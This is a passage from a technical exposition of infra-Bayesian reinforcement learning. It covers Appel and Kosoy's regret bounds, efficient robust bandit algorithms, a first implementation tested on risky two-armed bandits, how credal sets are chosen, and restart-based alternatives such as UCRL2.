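The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. In each round, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm looks for a random mixture of actions that either earns nearly as much as every remaining hypothesis promises or produces data that will soon count against the hypotheses that promise more. How well this can work depends on a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε). Roughly, it is the regret per round that the agent cannot avoid against hypotheses whose average squared distance from its predictions is at most ε². The regret against any true hypothesis is at most

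2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where α is the limit on total overestimated reward. If dec(ε) is proportional to ε, the first term is of order √(βT), so the average regret per round falls towards zero.

The theorem requires the environment to stay consistent with at least one listed hypothesis and the reward function to be known, with values between 0 and 1. For the average regret to vanish at a power-law rate, α and β must grow more slowly than T and dec(ε) must shrink at least as fast as some power of ε. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve such a rate. Between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds on regret can differ. When dec(ε) is proportional to √ε, the upper bound grows as T to the power 3/4 and the lower bound as √T.

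The framework covers Markov decision processes if each round is an episode of H steps, the action is a policy for the episode and the observation is the resulting trajectory. A hypothesis then gives every state-action pair a credal set at each step, and an opponent chooses a distribution from that set each time the agent visits the pair. This is a robust decision process with a rectangular set that the agent has to learn. For S states, A actions and T episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order √(H²S³AT), ignoring logarithms. An earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3. They assume that the hypothesis allows at least one pattern of behavior under which the expected reward for the rest of an episode never exceeds 1. With 10 steps, 20 states and 5 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below T after 4 million episodes.

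Their proof replaces each hypothesis with a simpler one that requires only that, for each state and step, the expected reward of one recommended action plus the expected value of the next state is at least some constant. Petrik and Russell's condition for a valid lower bound likewise requires only one inequality per state.

Instead of bounding each policy's value, the guarantee bounds the agent's average reward over the whole run. The expected average is at least V − regret/T for every true hypothesis, including the one with the highest V. Like UCRL2's regret bound, this does not ensure that the next action is safe. Suppose the agent's list contains "exactly 0.6" and "0.3 to 0.6", and it has bet on heads for 1,000 tosses with the bias at 0.6. If the bias then drops to 0.3, a single Hoeffding test on all the data needs about 154 more tosses to reject "exactly 0.6". During those tosses, the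 agent earns about 23 less than it would have from the sure payments. Its average is still good because it earned 150 more than the sure payments during the first 1,000 tosses.

A cautious agent could judge each action by the worst hypothesis that the data have not ruled out. This gives a valid lower bound on the next expected reward whenever a true hypothesis is among those remaining. But a wide hypothesis is true whenever a narrower one inside it is true, so data cannot rule out the wide one without also ruling out the narrow one. If the list includes "any bias is possible", the lower bound for the bet on heads stays at 0 forever.

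### When the computation is feasible

Appel and Kosoy do not address computing time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak addressed it for robust bandits, which are repeated decisions with no state carried over between rounds. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for a case in which actions and outcomes are points in two balls and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome, and an opponent may choose any outcome distribution whose average satisfies them. The set of solutions must also not be close to tangent to the outcome ball. The algorithm's regret over T rounds is of order √T, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

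The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of action and average outcome that it treats as possible. In the simpler version, it picks the action with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid and plays it for a block of about T^(2/3) rounds. If the combination of that action and the block's average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are few enlargements and the regret is of order T^(2/3). The better version also scores outcomes outside the ellipsoid and ends a block as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough, which reduces the regret to order √T. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from the researchers' notes.

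This ellipsoid starts small and grows to include possibilities as they occur, whereas a confidence region starts with every possibility and discards those the data contradict. The ellipsoid may therefore omit outcomes that the opponent is allowed to use but has not used yet. Regret can stay low despite the omission, because each surprise that adds to regret also leads to an enlargement. But a planner that needs a safety guarantee in advance cannot use the ellipsoid as its credal set.

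Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the shape formed by all distributions over a finite set) or letting the actions form a general polytope. In both cases, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is not.

Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, is efficient and has regret of order √(KT) with K actions over T rounds. In a decision process, however, each policy counts as an action, and 20 states with 5 actions each give about 95 trillion deterministic policies. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm for robust decision processes has a regret bound that grows as √T and is polynomial in the size of the process.

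### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. Its beliefs are a finite set of evaluators, each consisting of a weighted probability distribution and a fixed amount. An evaluator values a plan at the weighted expected reward plus the fixed amount, and the agent picks the plan whose lowest value over all evaluators is highest. The agent stores only the extreme points of the set, because the lowest value always occurs at one of them. After an observation, it drops the branches that did not happen but adds their value to the fixed amount, which keeps its preferences among plans consistent with those it had before.

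In one test, an infra-Bayesian agent chooses between two arms whose chances of giving a reward of 1 can change at every step, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. It always picks the second, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favors the first arm may get only 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues chose priors concentrated on single corners of the range, and they note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing in this test, so it would stay with the second arm even if the first kept giving more reward.

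In the second test, the agent does have to learn which of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and which pays 1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is the 0.7 arm, but no prior over whether the world is risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that pick the arm with the highest expected reward.

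| Agent | Catastrophe rate, 99% risky worlds | Median regret | Catastrophe rate, 1% risky worlds | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 0% | 39.6 |
| Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | same as correct prior | same as correct prior |

Regret is measured relative to the best policy for the actual world. The figures imply a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. Each pull therefore adds 9.6 to regret on average, so the median infra-Bayesian run in the risky worlds included one such pull. In the mostly safe worlds, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4, so a median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices. The infra-Bayesian agent gave up nearly all the available gain to avoid a danger present in 1% of worlds. The Bayesian agent did much worse only when its prior was badly wrong.

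The program handles only problems with no persistent state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and the researchers supply the sets by hand. Its regret against the best policy for the actual world still grows in proportion to time. It has not yet been tried on problems like learning credal sets for the transitions of a decision process.

### Where the sets come from

A list of hypotheses still has to include a true one, and Kosoy and Pathak assume that it does. If the coin's bias can fall to 0.2, the hypothesis "0.3 to 0.6" is false, and the regret theorem gives no guarantee for it. This is still a realizability assumption, now applied to credal sets instead of single models. It is weaker than before, because a hypothesis is true as long as its stated limits hold. An agent can also list several nested ranges, such as 0.3 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.7 and 0 to 1. The last is always true, so a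 mistake about the narrowest range lowers the guarantee instead of removing it.

Data can show that a set is too narrow, but not that it is wider than necessary, because the opponent may not have used all of it. The set's limits must therefore come partly from knowledge of the system. For the traffic lights, Kosoy suggests building an analytical model or a simulation and sorting its parameters into those that stay roughly constant and those that vary unpredictably.

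Treating a fixed parameter as varying can make an agent's lower bound far too low. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until an accident ends all reward, and its discount factor is 0.99. If the risk of an accident is fixed at 0.001 per step, the value is 91, and enough data will bring the agent's lower bound close to that. If the agent instead allows the risk to vary between 0 and 0.05, its robust value is 16.8, and no amount of data will raise it. Treating a varying risk as fixed makes the agent overconfident, as in the coin example.

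Irreversible harm is a separate difficulty. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a forum post, points out that neither theory explains well how to act when some mistakes are permanent. Appel and Kosoy's regret bound technically covers such environments but guarantees almost nothing in them. If one bad action can end all future reward, a consistent hypothesis must allow zero reward for every action in every round, so V is 0 and any behavior has low regret. The episodic version requires the damage to end with the episode.

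### Restarting when changes are rare

If the dynamics change only a few times, the agent can keep using confidence regions and throw away old data. Jaksch and colleagues prove a bound for UCRL2 when the transition probabilities and rewards change at most ℓ − 1 times in T steps. The agent restarts from nothing at steps i³/ℓ², rounded up, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it uses δ/ℓ² as its failure probability after each restart. If the diameter never exceeds D, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

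65 ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) D S √( A log(T/δ) ).

With four changes in a million steps, the agent restarts about 290 times, and the last restarts are roughly 10,000 steps apart. After a change, data from different models can mix only until the next restart, so at most four of the periods between restarts are affected. The confidence regions in the other periods are valid as usual, but the agent does not know which periods those are.

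An agent that keeps discarding old data never accumulates much. With 20 states and 10 actions, 10,000 steps spread evenly give each state-action pair 50 visits, but UCRL2's ball for a pair excludes nothing until the pair has about 1,200 visits. For a diameter of 30 and δ = 0.1, the regret bound falls below T only after about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps if the dynamics change four times, compared with 116 billion if they never change. Suilen and colleagues instead cap prior strengths, which discards old data more gradually and does not require knowing ℓ, but their method has no regret bound.

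Restarting is measured against a more demanding benchmark than infra-Bayesian learning. Jaksch and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy for each period between changes, whereas Appel and Kosoy compare it with the best reward it could guarantee against every change a hypothesis allows. The first comparison is more useful for a machine that is recalibrated twice a year. For the coin whose bias can change before every toss, ℓ can be as large as T, and the restart bound then exceeds T. With the hypothesis "0.3 to 0.6", the agent can still average nearly 0.45 per round in the betting problem, because the hypothesis's guarantee does not depend on how often the bias changes.
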